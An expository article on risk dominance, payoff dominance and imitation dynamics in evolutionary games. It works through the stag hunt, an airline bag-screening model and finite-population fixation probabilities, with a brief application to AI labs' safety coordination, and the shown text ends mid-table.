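# Risk Dominance and Preferred Outcomes in Evolutionary Games, and Their Use in Safety Choices

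## Two strategies in one population: payoffs, equilibria and imitation

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread or die out in a population when people copy whoever is doing well. Like ordinary game theory, it deals with situations in which the result of a choice depends on what somebody else chooses, but it assumes that people imitate others rather than work out their best move. John Maynard Smith and George Price gave the field its modern form in the 1970s to explain animal behaviour, which spreads in their models through offspring rather than imitation. Economists and philosophers later used it to explain customs and cooperation. In many of its models, the population settles on a habit that leaves everyone worse off than some other habit would. Safety precautions are prone to this problem because whoever takes a precaution bears its full burden, while the protection it provides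 can depend on what others do.

### Two airlines and a scanner

In 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Scotland. *Interdependent Security* (Heal, Kunreuther and Orszag, 2002) recounts that the bag containing the bomb started on another airline and was transferred to Pan Am. An airline that screens every bag its own passengers check in can therefore still lose a plane to a bag that a partner failed to screen.

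Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, a longer paper on the same problem, built a small model of this with invented numbers. Two identical airlines each decide whether to screen, at a cost of 95. An airline that does not screen runs a 10 per cent chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb among its own passengers' bags. An airline whose partner does not screen runs a 20 per cent chance of losing 1,000 to a transferred bag. A second bomb adds nothing to the damage of the first, so if neither airline screens, each expects to lose 100 from its own bags plus 200 × 0.9 from the other's, 280 in all. Each airline's payoff, counted as a loss from its normal income, is then:

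| | Partner screens | Partner does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Screen** | −95 | −295 |
| **Do not screen** | −100 | −280 |

Screening is better than not screening by 5 if the partner also screens, but worse by 15 if the partner does not. The scanner costs the same either way, but it removes an expected loss of 100 when the partner screens and only 80 when the partner does not. The difference arises because, without the partner's screening, a transferred bag still brings disaster in a fifth of the cases where the scanner would have caught a bomb.

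### Best replies and the kinds of game they make

A payoff table for two strategies needs only four numbers if the two players are in the same position. The notation u(A,B) means the payoff to a player using strategy A against a player using strategy B.

| | Meets A | Meets B |
|---|---|---|
| **Plays A** | u(A,A) | u(A,B) |
| **Plays B** | u(B,A) | u(B,B) |

A best reply is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice by the other player, the larger number in a column. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither player gains by switching alone. The airlines have two equilibria, one in which both screen and one in which neither does. The definition does not require the players to be well off, so neither screening is an equilibrium even though it gives each airline −280, compared with −95 when both screen.

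The price of the scanner determines the kind of game. If it costs less than 80, screening is the best reply to either choice by the other airline, so both airlines screen. Above 100, not screening is the best reply to either choice. Game theorists call a strategy dominant if it is better whatever the other player does, and a game with a dominant strategy has only one equilibrium. Risk dominance, which the next section defines, is a weaker property.

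That equilibrium can still be a bad one. Suppose the scanner costs 150. Each airline loses 150 if both screen and 280 if neither does. Yet each airline does better by not screening, whatever its partner does. It loses 100 instead of 150 if its partner screens, and 280 instead of 350 if its partner doesn't. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the game in which both players are worse off using their always-better strategy than they would be if both gave it up. The dilemma persists until the scanner's price reaches 280. Above that, the scanner costs more than the losses it prevents, and both airlines are better off without it.

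Between 80 and 100, where Kunreuther and Heal set their example, each choice is the best reply to itself. That is a coordination game. Nobody in it is tempted to exploit a careful partner, since an airline that knows its partner screens wants to screen too. What holds it back is doubt about the partner. (The reverse arrangement also exists, in which each strategy is the best reply to the other one. Populations playing such games settle into a stable mixture, and they matter less here.)

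People often say "prisoner's dilemma" when they may be looking at a coordination game. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the companies developing the most advanced AI. Whether it fits depends on whether a company would earn more by pressing ahead after its rivals had really slowed down than by slowing down alongside them, which outsiders cannot see. Public statements do not settle the matter, because players in either game would welcome a binding joint agreement. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that AI development needs to slow, and the industry's proposals depend on the companies acting together. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* is a slightly better clue. It says the company may adjust its safety requirements if a rival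 releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a policy would be pointless in a prisoner's dilemma played once, where the best reply is the same whatever the rival does, but it would make sense in a coordination game or in a prisoner's dilemma that the same firms play repeatedly.

### The stag hunt

The standard example of a coordination game comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who described hunters who can catch a deer only if each stays at his post, but who tend to chase any hare that passes. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, assigns payoffs to the story. Two hunters each choose stag or hare. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does. A hunter who chooses stag gets 4 if the other does too, and 0 otherwise.

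| | Meets stag | Meets hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunts stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hunts hare** | 3 | 3 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to hare loses 1. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to stag alone loses 3. Everyone prefers the first equilibrium, and the only good reason for a hunter to choose hare is that he does not trust his partner to hunt stag.

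Skyrms thinks the stag hunt deserves at least as much attention as the prisoner's dilemma, partly because repetition can turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. His example starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator 1. After every round there is a 60 per cent chance of another, so a pair plays 2.5 rounds on average. Players either always defect or use a "trigger" strategy, cooperating until the other player defects and defecting from then on. Two trigger players earn 3 a round, or 7.5 each in total. A defector who meets a trigger player gets 4 in the first round and 2 a round afterwards, or 7 in total, so trigger is the best reply to trigger. Two defectors earn 5 each, and a trigger player who meets a defector earns only 4, so defection is still the best reply to defection.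 The threat of retaliation in later rounds removes the temptation to exploit a cooperator, but players still have to trust that the other is not a defector from the start. If the chance of another round is below 50 per cent, defection is the best reply to both strategies and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

### Copying the successful

When a game has two equilibria, a player can't identify the best reply without knowing what the other player will choose. Kunreuther and Heal call the outcome of their game indeterminate. The evolutionary approach replaces the two reasoning players with a large population whose members meet in random pairs, earn their payoffs, and occasionally copy the strategy of someone who did better.

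Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, distinguish two interpretations of the mathematics. In the biological interpretation, payoffs are offspring and strategies pass from parent to child. In the cultural interpretation, which suits firms and their precautions, payoffs are money or other success and strategies spread by imitation. Mailath (1997), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, points out that imitators need to know only what worked, not why, so they do not have to understand the game or even realise that they are in one.

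A simple copying rule is enough to produce an equation. Let x be the share of the population that plays A. From time to time a player picks another member at random and compares payoffs. If the other did better, the player switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The chance that a B player looks at an A player is x(1 − x), and the chance of the reverse is the same, so the net flow between the strategies depends on which of them earns more on average:

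rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × (average payoff of A − average payoff of B)

This is the replicator equation for two strategies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) credits Karl Schlag with the proof, in 1998, that this copying rule leads to it. The factor x(1 − x) is zero when everyone plays the same strategy, because there is then nobody different to copy. A population without a single stag hunter will never learn to hunt stag by imitation alone; some newcomer or experimenter has to try it first. (The chance that one such newcomer's strategy takes over the whole population is its fixation probability, which becomes important once populations are finite.)

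In a prisoner's dilemma, defectors earn more than cooperators in any mixture, so under the equation their share grows towards 100% from any start that includes some defectors. Average income falls as their share grows, even though each individual who copies a higher earner has compared the incomes correctly.

Mailath acknowledges that the players in these models are naive. They do not consider how their own behaviour will change other people's, and they treat the past as a guide to the future even while everyone around them is changing too. This is acceptable in a population of thousands but harder to defend in a small group, where members would notice that they influence one another and blind imitation would be a poor policy. An industry with four or five large firms is such a group, so applying results from imitation models to it requires further argument.

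### The tipping share

In a coordination game the equation does not always push the same way, because which strategy earns more depends on how common each one is. Players meet at random, so someone who plays A meets another A player with probability x and a B player with probability 1 − x. The average payoffs are:

A earns x·u(A,A) + (1 − x)·u(A,B)

B earns x·u(B,A) + (1 − x)·u(B,B)

Subtracting the second line from the first, A is ahead when

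x·[u(A,A) − u(B,A)] > (1 − x)·[u(B,B) − u(A,B)]

The bracket on the left is the advantage of playing A against an A player, and the one on the right is the advantage of playing B against a B player. In a coordination game both are positive. Setting the two sides equal and solving for x gives the tipping share:

x* = [u(B,B) − u(A,B)] / [u(A,A) − u(B,A) + u(B,B) − u(A,B)]

When the share of A players is above x*, they earn more than the others, who copy them until the share reaches 1. Below x*, the reverse happens and the share falls to 0. At x*, the two strategies earn the same, so the mixture could in principle last, but any small disturbance sends the share towards 0 or 1.

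For the stag hunt, let A be stag and B be hare. Then x* = (3 − 0) / [(4 − 3) + (3 − 0)] = 0.75. A population that starts with 80 per cent stag hunters ends up hunting stag, since they average 3.2 against the hare hunters' 3. One that starts with 70 per cent ends up hunting hare, since stag then averages only 2.8. Skyrms concludes that, under dynamics of this kind, a population that already hunts hare cannot switch to stag, because a few people who try stag do worse than their neighbours and soon go back.

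The tipping share depends on the payoffs. In Mailath's version, workers on a team choose high or low effort, with payoffs like those of the stag hunt except that joint success yields 5 instead of 4, and the tipping share is 0.6. In Skyrms's repeated dilemma it is two thirds, counting trigger players as A. If every starting mixture is equally likely, the tipping share is also the probability that Mailath's team ends up at low effort (0.6) or that Rousseau's hunters end up with hares (0.75).

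If the two airlines are treated as members of a large population that meet in pairs, their game has the same tipping share as the stag hunt. Screening is ahead by 5 against a screener and behind by 15 against a non-screener, so x* is 15/20, or 0.75. The stakes differ, however. Hare hunters each earn 3 when they could earn 4 if all hunted stag, while airlines without scanners each lose 280 when they could lose 95 if all screened. This difference doesn't affect the tipping share because the formula doesn't compare u(A,A) with u(B,B). Each bracket compares two strategies against the same opponent. Copiers also make only this comparison, since everyone in the population faces the same mixture at the same time. Subtracting a further 1,000 from both payoffs against a non-screener would therefore make a population without scanners far worse off but leave the tipping share unchanged.

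When a coordination game has two outcomes that can each sustain themselves, the one that is better for the people involved is not necessarily the one that is likely to arise.

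## Two tests: which outcome is better for all, and which strategy is risk-dominant

Harsanyi and Selten (1988), in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, set out to find a single solution for every game, including games with several equilibria. They compared equilibria by payoff dominance, which is based on what the players earn in each equilibrium, and by risk dominance, which is based on how safe it is to play one's part in an equilibrium when unsure what the other player will do. In the stag hunt, the two criteria favor different equilibria.

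### What is better for everyone

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player at least as much as any other equilibrium does, and gives some player more. In the stag hunt, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is for both players to hunt stag, which gives each player 4 instead of 3. For the two airlines with a scanner that costs 95, it is for both to screen.

Payoff dominance compares only equilibria, so it is a poor guide to whether a population has settled on a bad outcome. In the airlines' prisoner's dilemma, where the scanner costs 150, the only equilibrium is for neither airline to screen. That outcome is payoff-dominant by default, even though both airlines would do better if both screened.

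A simpler comparison catches this. The preferred collective outcome is whichever uniform population, all A or all B, has the higher average payoff. Players in a uniform population only ever meet their own kind, so A is the preferred collective outcome when

u(A,A) > u(B,B)

When screening costs 150, it is the preferred collective outcome because −150 is better than −280, even though each airline would abandon it. In a symmetric coordination game, both uniform populations are equilibria, and the two comparisons agree.

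The test for the preferred collective outcome compares only the two uniform populations, but a mixed population sometimes earns more on average than either. The test also counts only the players' payoffs, so passengers in the scanner example matter only through what a lost plane costs the airlines.

### Deviation losses

Risk dominance starts from what a player loses by leaving an equilibrium alone, while the other player stays. In a symmetric game the two deviation losses are

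loss at A = u(A,A) − u(B,A)

loss at B = u(B,B) − u(A,B)

The same two bracketed terms appear in the tipping share. In the stag hunt, they equal 1 for stag and 3 for hare.

Harsanyi and Selten multiplied the two players' losses at each equilibrium and called the equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominant. For stag the product is 1 × 1 = 1, and for hare it is 3 × 3 = 9, so hare is risk-dominant. Each airline loses 5 if both screen and 15 if neither does. The products are 25 and 225, so not screening is risk-dominant.

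Multiplying makes no difference in a symmetric game, but it matters when the players' payoffs differ. If one player counts in cents instead of dollars, both products grow a hundredfold and the comparison stays the same, whereas a comparison of sums could change. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, trace the rule to Nash's theory of bargaining, in which the two sides settle on the agreement that maximises the product of their gains. Harsanyi and Selten wanted their theory to reproduce that result. In one of Nash's examples, the products are 30 and 6, and Nash remarked that people who played it tended towards the equilibrium with 30.

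The rule's origin in bargaining theory gives two hunters little reason to follow it, but Harsanyi and Selten also derived it from axioms, which van Damme (2002) sets out in *Strategic Equilibrium*. Under these axioms, either one equilibrium risk-dominates the other or they tie. They tie if the game is symmetric and each player prefers a different equilibrium. Making the risk-dominant equilibrium more attractive to one player cannot make it risk-dominated. The derivation depends most on the axiom that if two games have the same best replies to every belief, the same equilibrium must be risk-dominant in both.

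That last axiom rules out any appeal to what is better for everyone. Lahiri (2026), in *Stochastic Dominance and Generalized Risk-Dominance for 2×2 Coordination Games*, gives an example with slightly different stag hunt payoffs. Stag earns 5 against stag and 0 against hare, while hare earns 4 against stag and 2 against hare. Subtracting 4 from both payoffs against a stag hunter doesn't change either hunter's best replies, because stag still earns 1 more than hare there. But hunting stag together now earns each hunter 1, while hunting hare together still earns each 2. Hare remains risk-dominant, but the payoff-dominant equilibrium switches from stag to hare.

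### Three statements of one condition

In a symmetric game the two players have the same losses, so each product is a square. Comparing the products then amounts to comparing the losses themselves, and A is risk-dominant when

u(A,A) − u(B,A) > u(B,B) − u(A,B)

Moving the negative terms across gives

u(A,A) + u(A,B) > u(B,A) + u(B,B)

This sum inequality is the most convenient form because it only requires adding up each row of a payoff table. Stag's row adds up to 4 and hare's to 6. The airlines' rows add up to −390 for screening and −380 for not screening.

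Dividing both sides of the inequality by two gives the average payoff of A on the left and of B on the right, against a partner who is equally likely to play either. The risk-dominant strategy is therefore the best reply to a 50–50 belief about the other player. A hunter with that belief expects a payoff of 2 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare.

The condition also has a meaning for populations. In terms of deviation losses, the tipping share is the loss at B divided by the sum of the two. A's basin of attraction is the range of starting shares from which the population ends up all A. It runs from the tipping share up to 1, so its size is

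loss at A / (loss at A + loss at B)

This exceeds one half exactly when the loss at A is the larger of the two. Stag's basin is 1/4 and hare's is 3/4.

The size of a strategy's basin gives more information than whether the strategy is risk-dominant. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) compares two games in which each player gets 1 if both hunt stag and 0 if both hunt hare, and a hare hunter who meets a stag hunter gets −1. In one game a lone stag hunter gets −1, and stag's basin is two thirds. In the other he gets −100, and the basin shrinks to about 2 per cent, even though hunting stag together is better than hunting hare together by the same amount in both games.

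### Which test comes first

Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance when the two tests conflict. In their 1988 theory, rational hunters hunt stag because each can rely on the other to see their common interest. Van Damme does not find their arguments fully convincing, and notes that Harsanyi and Selten concede much of the point in their postscript, in response to an objection by Robert Aumann.

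Aumann argued that talking beforehand can be worthless in such games. Van Damme illustrates this with a stag hunt in which a hare hunter gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 2 if the other hunts hare. A player who has already decided on hare still gains by persuading his partner to hunt stag. He will therefore propose stag whatever he means to do, and the partner learns nothing from the proposal. Skyrms's hunters don't have this problem, since a hare hunter gets 3 either way and has no motive to mislead anyone. The airlines do, because an airline that doesn't intend to buy a scanner loses 100 if its partner screens and 280 if its partner doesn't, which gives it a motive to announce that it will screen.

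Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, use a bet to argue against payoff dominance. You win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet, but lose $90,000 if that person declines. Both accepting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but accepting only makes sense if you are more than 90 per cent sure that the other person will accept. Van Damme and Carlsson believe many people would hesitate even after talking it over.

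In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) measured the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy, estimated from these how probable each equilibrium was, and took the most probable one as the solution. According to Lahiri, this reversed the 1988 order of priority by putting risk dominance first.

Lahiri is not satisfied with that either, because someone who knows a partner's habits has no reason to start from a 50–50 belief. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 0, 4 and 2, suppose a hunter thinks his partner is seven times as likely to lean towards stag as towards hare. Stag is then the better choice under Lahiri's generalised test. This seems right as far as it goes, but we still have to explain where such beliefs come from.

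### A small doubt about the payoffs

Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, derived the 50–50 belief instead of assuming it. They supposed that players observe the payoffs of their game with a small error, and proved that, as the error shrinks to zero, rational players in two-player, two-strategy games must choose the risk-dominant strategy.

The argument is easiest to follow in a version of Skyrms's stag hunt. Hunting stag together still yields 4 and hunting it alone yields 0, but hunting hare now yields h, which depends on how many hares are in the forest. Before looking around, the hunters consider all values of h equally likely over a wide range, from below 0 to above 4. Each then makes his own slightly inaccurate estimate of h and knows that the other has done the same.

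A hunter who estimates h at more than 4 hunts hare whatever he expects of his partner, since stag never yields more than 4. A hunter whose estimate is slightly below 4 also hunts hare. His partner's estimate is as likely to be higher than his own as lower, so there is almost an even chance that it is above 4 and the partner hunts hare. Stag is therefore worth at most slightly more than 2 to him, while hare is worth nearly 4.

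Both hunters can work this out, so the cut-off above which everyone hunts hare drops a little below 4. A hunter whose estimate is exactly at the new cut-off again sees at least an even chance that his partner will hunt hare, so stag is worth at most 2 to him. He prefers hare whenever it is worth more than that, so the cut-off keeps falling until it reaches 2. A similar argument works upward from 0, below which everyone hunts stag. A hunter whose estimate is just above 0 sees at least an even chance that his partner will hunt stag, so this cut-off rises until it also reaches 2.

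The hunters therefore hunt stag if they estimate h at less than 2 and hare if they estimate it at more than 2. This is the sum inequality again, since 4 + 0 exceeds h + h only when h is below 2. With hare worth 3, as in Skyrms's version, they hunt hare. Each may know the value to within a hundredth, and so know that both would earn more from stag, but this is not common knowledge. Each must allow for the possibility that his partner thinks that he thinks, and so on through many steps, that hares are worth more than 4.

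The size of the error does not matter, provided it is not zero. Van Damme and Carlsson also found that, for two players and two strategies, the result holds for many prior beliefs and patterns of error. However, the players must think that either strategy could be dominant. For the airlines, this means believing in advance that the scanner price could be below 80 or above 100.

It also requires the players to be unsure about something they share. Van Damme and Carlsson describe another kind of uncertainty, which is closer to Rousseau's story. Each hunter has a small, independent chance that an irresistible hare runs past him, unseen by his partner. With Skyrms's payoffs, two hunters who meet no such hare can go on hunting stag as long as that chance is at most a quarter. Cooperation does not unravel, because neither hunter can infer from what he sees whether a hare has run past the other.

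Morris, Rob and Shin (1995), in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*, stated a more general condition that also covers games with more than two actions. An equilibrium's p-dominance is the minimum probability a player must assign to the others playing their part for it to be worth playing his own. In a symmetric two-strategy game, this is the tipping share. The players end up in an equilibrium whenever its p-dominance is below the "belief potential" of their information, a number that depends on what each player knows about the others.

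Public information weakens the noise argument. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, list the criticism that the result depends on how precise private signals are relative to public ones. If the players can all watch a market price, for instance, they can use it to coordinate, and the game has several equilibria again. The noise argument therefore gives much less reason to expect the risk-dominant choice when people judge a common situation from the same published figures than when they judge it separately.

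### More than two players

The theories of equilibrium selection that van Damme and Carlsson compared all select the same equilibrium in the two-player stag hunt, but they generally select different ones when there are three or more players.

Suppose N hunters go out, and stag pays each of them 1 if all N hunt it and 0 if anyone leaves. Hare pays h for certain, with h between 0 and 1. Under each theory the hunters should hunt stag if h is below some limit and hare if it is above. The limits follow from what a hunter assumes about the others:

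| What a hunter assumes about the others | Limit with 2 hunters | 3 hunters | 10 hunters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hunt stag or all hunt hare, with equal chances (Güth) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Each hunts stag independently with probability 1 − h (Harsanyi and Selten) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Any number of them, from none to all, is equally likely to hunt stag (van Damme and Carlsson) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
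| Each tosses a coin (Güth and Kalkofen) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.002 |

Harsanyi and Selten's theory derives the probability 1 − h from a thought experiment. Each hunter believes that the others will either all hunt stag or all hunt hare, and assigns some probability to stag. He hunts stag if that probability exceeds h. An outsider who knows nothing about that probability treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and so expects him to hunt stag with probability 1 − h. Each hunter then adopts the outsider's forecast for the others.

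Van Damme and Carlsson's assumption follows from the noise argument. A hunter whose estimate is at the cut-off is equally likely to have any rank in the group, from the highest estimate to the lowest, so every number of others below the cut-off is equally likely. The probability that all of them are below it is therefore 1/N, the limit in the table.

With two hunters, every assumption in the table reduces to a 50–50 belief when hare is worth exactly half as much as stag. With ten hunters and a hare worth 0.15, van Damme and Carlsson's hunters choose hare, while Harsanyi and Selten's choose stag. Their choices differ because they make different assumptions about how closely the others' choices are linked, which cannot be determined from the payoffs alone. Pauzner and co-authors extended the noise approach to games with many players and many actions, where a higher action by one player makes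 higher actions more attractive to the rest. They proved that a vanishing error still leaves only one outcome, but which one may depend on the details of the error. Calling a precaution risk-dominant for a whole industry therefore means little without specifying which of these rules applies.

### Two traps

The "risk" in risk dominance is uncertainty about the other player and has no direct connection with the chance of disaster. At a scanner price of 95, not screening is risk-dominant, although each airline has a 28 per cent chance of losing 1,000 if neither screens and no chance if both do. Not screening is safer only in the sense that an airline with a 50–50 belief about its partner expects to lose 190 by not screening and 195 by screening.

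The size of a disaster can still affect which strategy is risk-dominant, but only through the part of the loss that a player's own choice changes. If the loss from a bomb is 1,100 instead of 1,000, the deviation losses become 15 when both airlines screen and 7 when neither does, and screening becomes risk-dominant. A catastrophe that does the same harm to careful and careless players leaves both deviation losses unchanged, so it gives nobody a reason to be careful, however large it is.

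The term "risk-dominant" can also mislead in games with a single equilibrium. Van Damme defines risk dominance between two equilibria, where a player who deviates from either one on their own does worse. Evolutionary game theorists extend the sum inequality to games in which one strategy is strictly dominant, and call that strategy risk-dominant. The inequality holds because a strategy that does better against each opponent also has the larger row total. But these games have no second equilibrium, so the inequality does not select between equilibria.

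The product rule cannot be extended in this way. In the prisoner's dilemma that Skyrms uses, a cooperator who switches to defection against another cooperator gains 1, so the "loss" from switching at mutual cooperation is −1. At mutual defection, the loss is 1. Multiplying the two players' losses gives 1 in both cases, so the rule gives a tie even though defection is always better. Comparing the row totals, 4 for cooperation and 6 for defection, correctly favors defection.

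The scanner shows how the same inequality means different things as the price rises:

| Price of the scanner | Kind of game | Preferred collective outcome | Larger row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | Screening is dominant | Screening | Screening |
| 80 to 90 | Coordination game | Screening | Screening |
| 90 to 100 | Coordination game | Screening | Not screening |
| 100 to 280 | Prisoner's dilemma | Screening | Not screening |
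| Above 280 | Not screening is dominant | Not screening | Not screening |

At scanner prices between 90 and 280, both airlines would be better off with scanners, yet not screening has the larger row total. At 95, an airline would buy a scanner if it became confident enough that its partner would too. At 150, buying one wouldn't be worthwhile even if the partner were certain to do the same, so only a change in the payoffs would help. Someone who reads that safety is "risk-dominated" in an evolutionary model therefore has to check which of these two kinds of game it is. The models use the same inequality for both because, under certain conditions, it also determines which of two strategies imitation favours in a finite population.

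## Why imitation in a finite population favours the risk-dominant strategy

Under the replicator equation, the equilibrium that a population reaches in a coordination game depends entirely on where it starts. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, showed that the starting point stops mattering in the long run if players occasionally make mistakes. In their model the more successful strategy still gains followers, but the population is finite, and in every period each player has a small chance of switching strategy at random. In a two-strategy coordination game with rare mistakes, a large population spends nearly all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

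### Counting mistakes

Suppose 100 of Skyrms's hunters each hunt once with every other hunter in each period. Each hunter then adopts whichever strategy earned more on average, but has a small chance of picking the other by mistake.

Hunting stag earns more than hunting hare only when at least 76 of the 100 players hunt stag. The population therefore leaves the hare equilibrium only if 76 players hunt stag by mistake in the same period, but it can leave the stag equilibrium if 25 hunt hare by mistake. Each of the 75 remaining stag hunters then has a partner who hunts stag in 74 of 99 hunts, and averages 2.99, below the 3 that hunting hare yields.

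Suppose one choice in ten is a mistake. At least 25 of the 100 hunters then make mistakes in the same period about once in 77,000 periods, while at least 76 do so about once in 10⁵⁴ periods. Rarer mistakes lengthen both waits and widen the gap between them. If each hunter makes a mistake with a small probability ε, the probability of 76 mistakes is roughly ε⁵¹ times the probability of 25, so the share of time spent hunting stag approaches zero as ε does.

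The same count works for any coordination game. For a population to reach all A, the share of players who must err is A's tipping share. For it to leave all A, the share who must err is one minus the tipping share. If A is risk-dominant, its tipping share is below one half, so fewer players must err to reach all A than to leave it.

Which equilibrium is better for everyone does not affect which one the population selects, except in a special case. Mailath and colleagues note that the population selects the better equilibrium if both strategies have the same worst possible payoff. In a coordination game, this can only happen if u(A,B) equals u(B,A). Those two terms then cancel from the sum inequality, which leaves u(A,A) > u(B,B), the test for the preferred collective outcome. The stag hunt does not meet this condition, because a stag hunter's worst payoff is 0 and a hare hunter always gets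 3.

The weakness of the argument is that the process it describes is slow. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, point out that the wait grows exponentially with population size, because all the mistakes have to coincide. They instead use a process in which a single mistake can be enough.

### Unreliable copying

Copying is unreliable in that process, so people sometimes imitate someone who did worse than they did. Many models of cooperation and safety use it. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) uses it to study whether people who propose binding agreements can spread through a population, and the same four researchers later used it in their model of a technology race.

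At each step, one randomly chosen player looks at another and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp{−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)})

where exp{y} means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power y. This is the Fermi rule, which *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* took from statistical physics. The selection strength β sets how much payoffs matter. If β is zero, the player copies with probability one half whatever the payoffs are. If the other player earned 1 more, the probability is 52.5 per cent at β = 0.1, 73 per cent at β = 1 and almost 100 per cent at β = 10.

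The effect of a given β depends on the units of the payoffs. At β = 0.1, hunters whose payoffs differ by 1 copy each other almost at random. The two airlines' payoffs can differ by nearly 200, and the same β then makes copying almost certain to favour the higher payoff.

### From one newcomer to the whole population

Suppose that j of the Z players use strategy A and that everybody meets everybody else. Nobody meets themselves, so an A player has j − 1 partners who play A and a B player has j:

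A earns [(j − 1)·u(A,A) + (Z − j)·u(A,B)] / (Z − 1)

B earns [j·u(B,A) + (Z − j − 1)·u(B,B)] / (Z − 1)

Let D(j) be A's lead, the first line minus the second. The number of A players rises by one if a B player looks at an A player and copies, and falls by one if an A player looks at a B player and copies. The probabilities of these two events in a given step are

up: (j/Z) × ((Z − j)/Z) × 1 / (1 + exp{−β·D(j)})

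down: (j/Z) × ((Z − j)/Z) × 1 / (1 + exp{β·D(j)})

Dividing the second by the first leaves only exp{−β·D(j)}. The Fermi rule is convenient because this simple ratio gives exact results at any selection strength.

Without new mistakes, the number of A players wanders up and down until it reaches 0 or Z and then stays there. Let φ(j) be the chance that it ends at Z. Obviously φ(0) = 0 and φ(Z) = 1. In between, the chance now must equal the average of the chances one step later, and Traulsen and Hauert rearrange this into

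φ(j + 1) − φ(j) = exp{−β·D(j)} × [φ(j) − φ(j − 1)]

Each extra A player therefore adds exp{−β·D(j)} times as much to A's chances as the previous one did. All the additions together make 1, which gives the size of the first one:

φ(1) = 1 / (1 + the sum, for k from 1 to Z − 1, of exp{−β·[D(1) + … + D(k)]})

This is A's fixation probability, the chance that a single A player's strategy takes over a population of B players. Call it ρ(A). The last addition, from φ(Z − 1) to 1, is the chance that A fails to take over when only one B player is left, so it is B's fixation probability, ρ(B). To get from the first addition to the last, one multiplies by every exp{−β·D(j)} on the way. Hence

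ρ(A) / ρ(B) = exp{β × [D(1) + D(2) + … + D(Z − 1)]}

and adding up the leads gives

ρ(A) / ρ(B) = exp{(β/2) × [(Z − 2)(u(A,A) − u(B,B)) + Z(u(A,B) − u(B,A))]}

In a large population, Z − 2 is close enough to Z that the exponent is approximately βZ/2 times the difference between the row totals, u(A,A) + u(A,B) and u(B,A) + u(B,B). A newcomer playing A is therefore more likely to take over than a newcomer playing B exactly when A has the larger row total. As long as β is above zero, its value affects how lopsided the odds are but not which strategy they favour.

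For one strategy to take over, the population has to pass through every mixture, from one with a single A player to one with a single B player. Averaged over all these mixtures, half of a player's partners use A and half use B. This is the same split as the 50–50 belief in the previous section, although players in this model hold no beliefs about each other.

The derivation does not require two equilibria, so it also applies to the airlines' prisoner's dilemma, where the scanner costs 150 and the row totals are −500 for screening and −380 for not screening. Evolutionary modellers can therefore use one inequality for both kinds of game.

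### When the population is small

The exact condition, before Z is allowed to grow, is

(Z − 2)·u(A,A) + Z·u(A,B) > Z·u(B,A) + (Z − 2)·u(B,B)

Antal and colleagues give a game in which the favoured strategy depends on population size. A earns 10 against A and 3 against B, while B earns 11 against A and 1 against B. A should be favoured because its row total is 13 and B's is 12, but this holds only in populations of 19 or more. B is favoured in populations of 17 or fewer, and the two are level at 18.

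The finite-population correction can be large for precautions. If the scanner costs 85, screening is risk-dominant, with a row total of −370 against −380 for not screening, but imitation favours screening only if there are more than 39 airlines.

The reason is easiest to see with two airlines, only one of which has a scanner. That airline gets −285 and the other gets −100, because the first airline's scanner protects the second. An airline that copies whoever does better will give up its scanner, without considering that this removes the protection that made the other airline look successful. In a large population, one airline's switch barely affects the others, so the mistake matters little. Most industries that raise safety worries have far fewer than 39 large firms, so a modeller who uses the plain row totals may predict the wrong direction.

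### The share of time in each state

Fixation probabilities describe a single attempt at a takeover. To study a population's long-run behaviour, modellers let players sometimes try a random strategy instead of copying (called mutation or exploration), and assume that this is very rare. If each new strategy dies out or takes over before the next mutation occurs, everyone nearly always plays the same strategy. Antal and colleagues say this requires a mutation rate far below 1/Z² per step, which for Z = 100 players means much less than one mutation in 10,000 steps.

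The population then moves between just two states. It leaves all B whenever an A newcomer succeeds, with probability ρ(A) per attempt, and leaves all A with probability ρ(B) per attempt. Over a long time it must make as many moves in one direction as in the other, so

share of time at all A = ρ(A) / [ρ(A) + ρ(B)]

This share and the corresponding share for all B make up the stationary distribution. Han and colleagues compute this distribution for five strategies at once from the fixation probabilities of each pair.

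For 100 hunters, with stag as A and hare as B, the exponent in the ratio is (β/2) × (98 × 1 − 100 × 3), or −101β. The results at three selection strengths are:

| Selection strength β | A lone stag hunter takes over | A lone hare hunter takes over | Share of time all hunt stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.41% | 1.14% | 27% |
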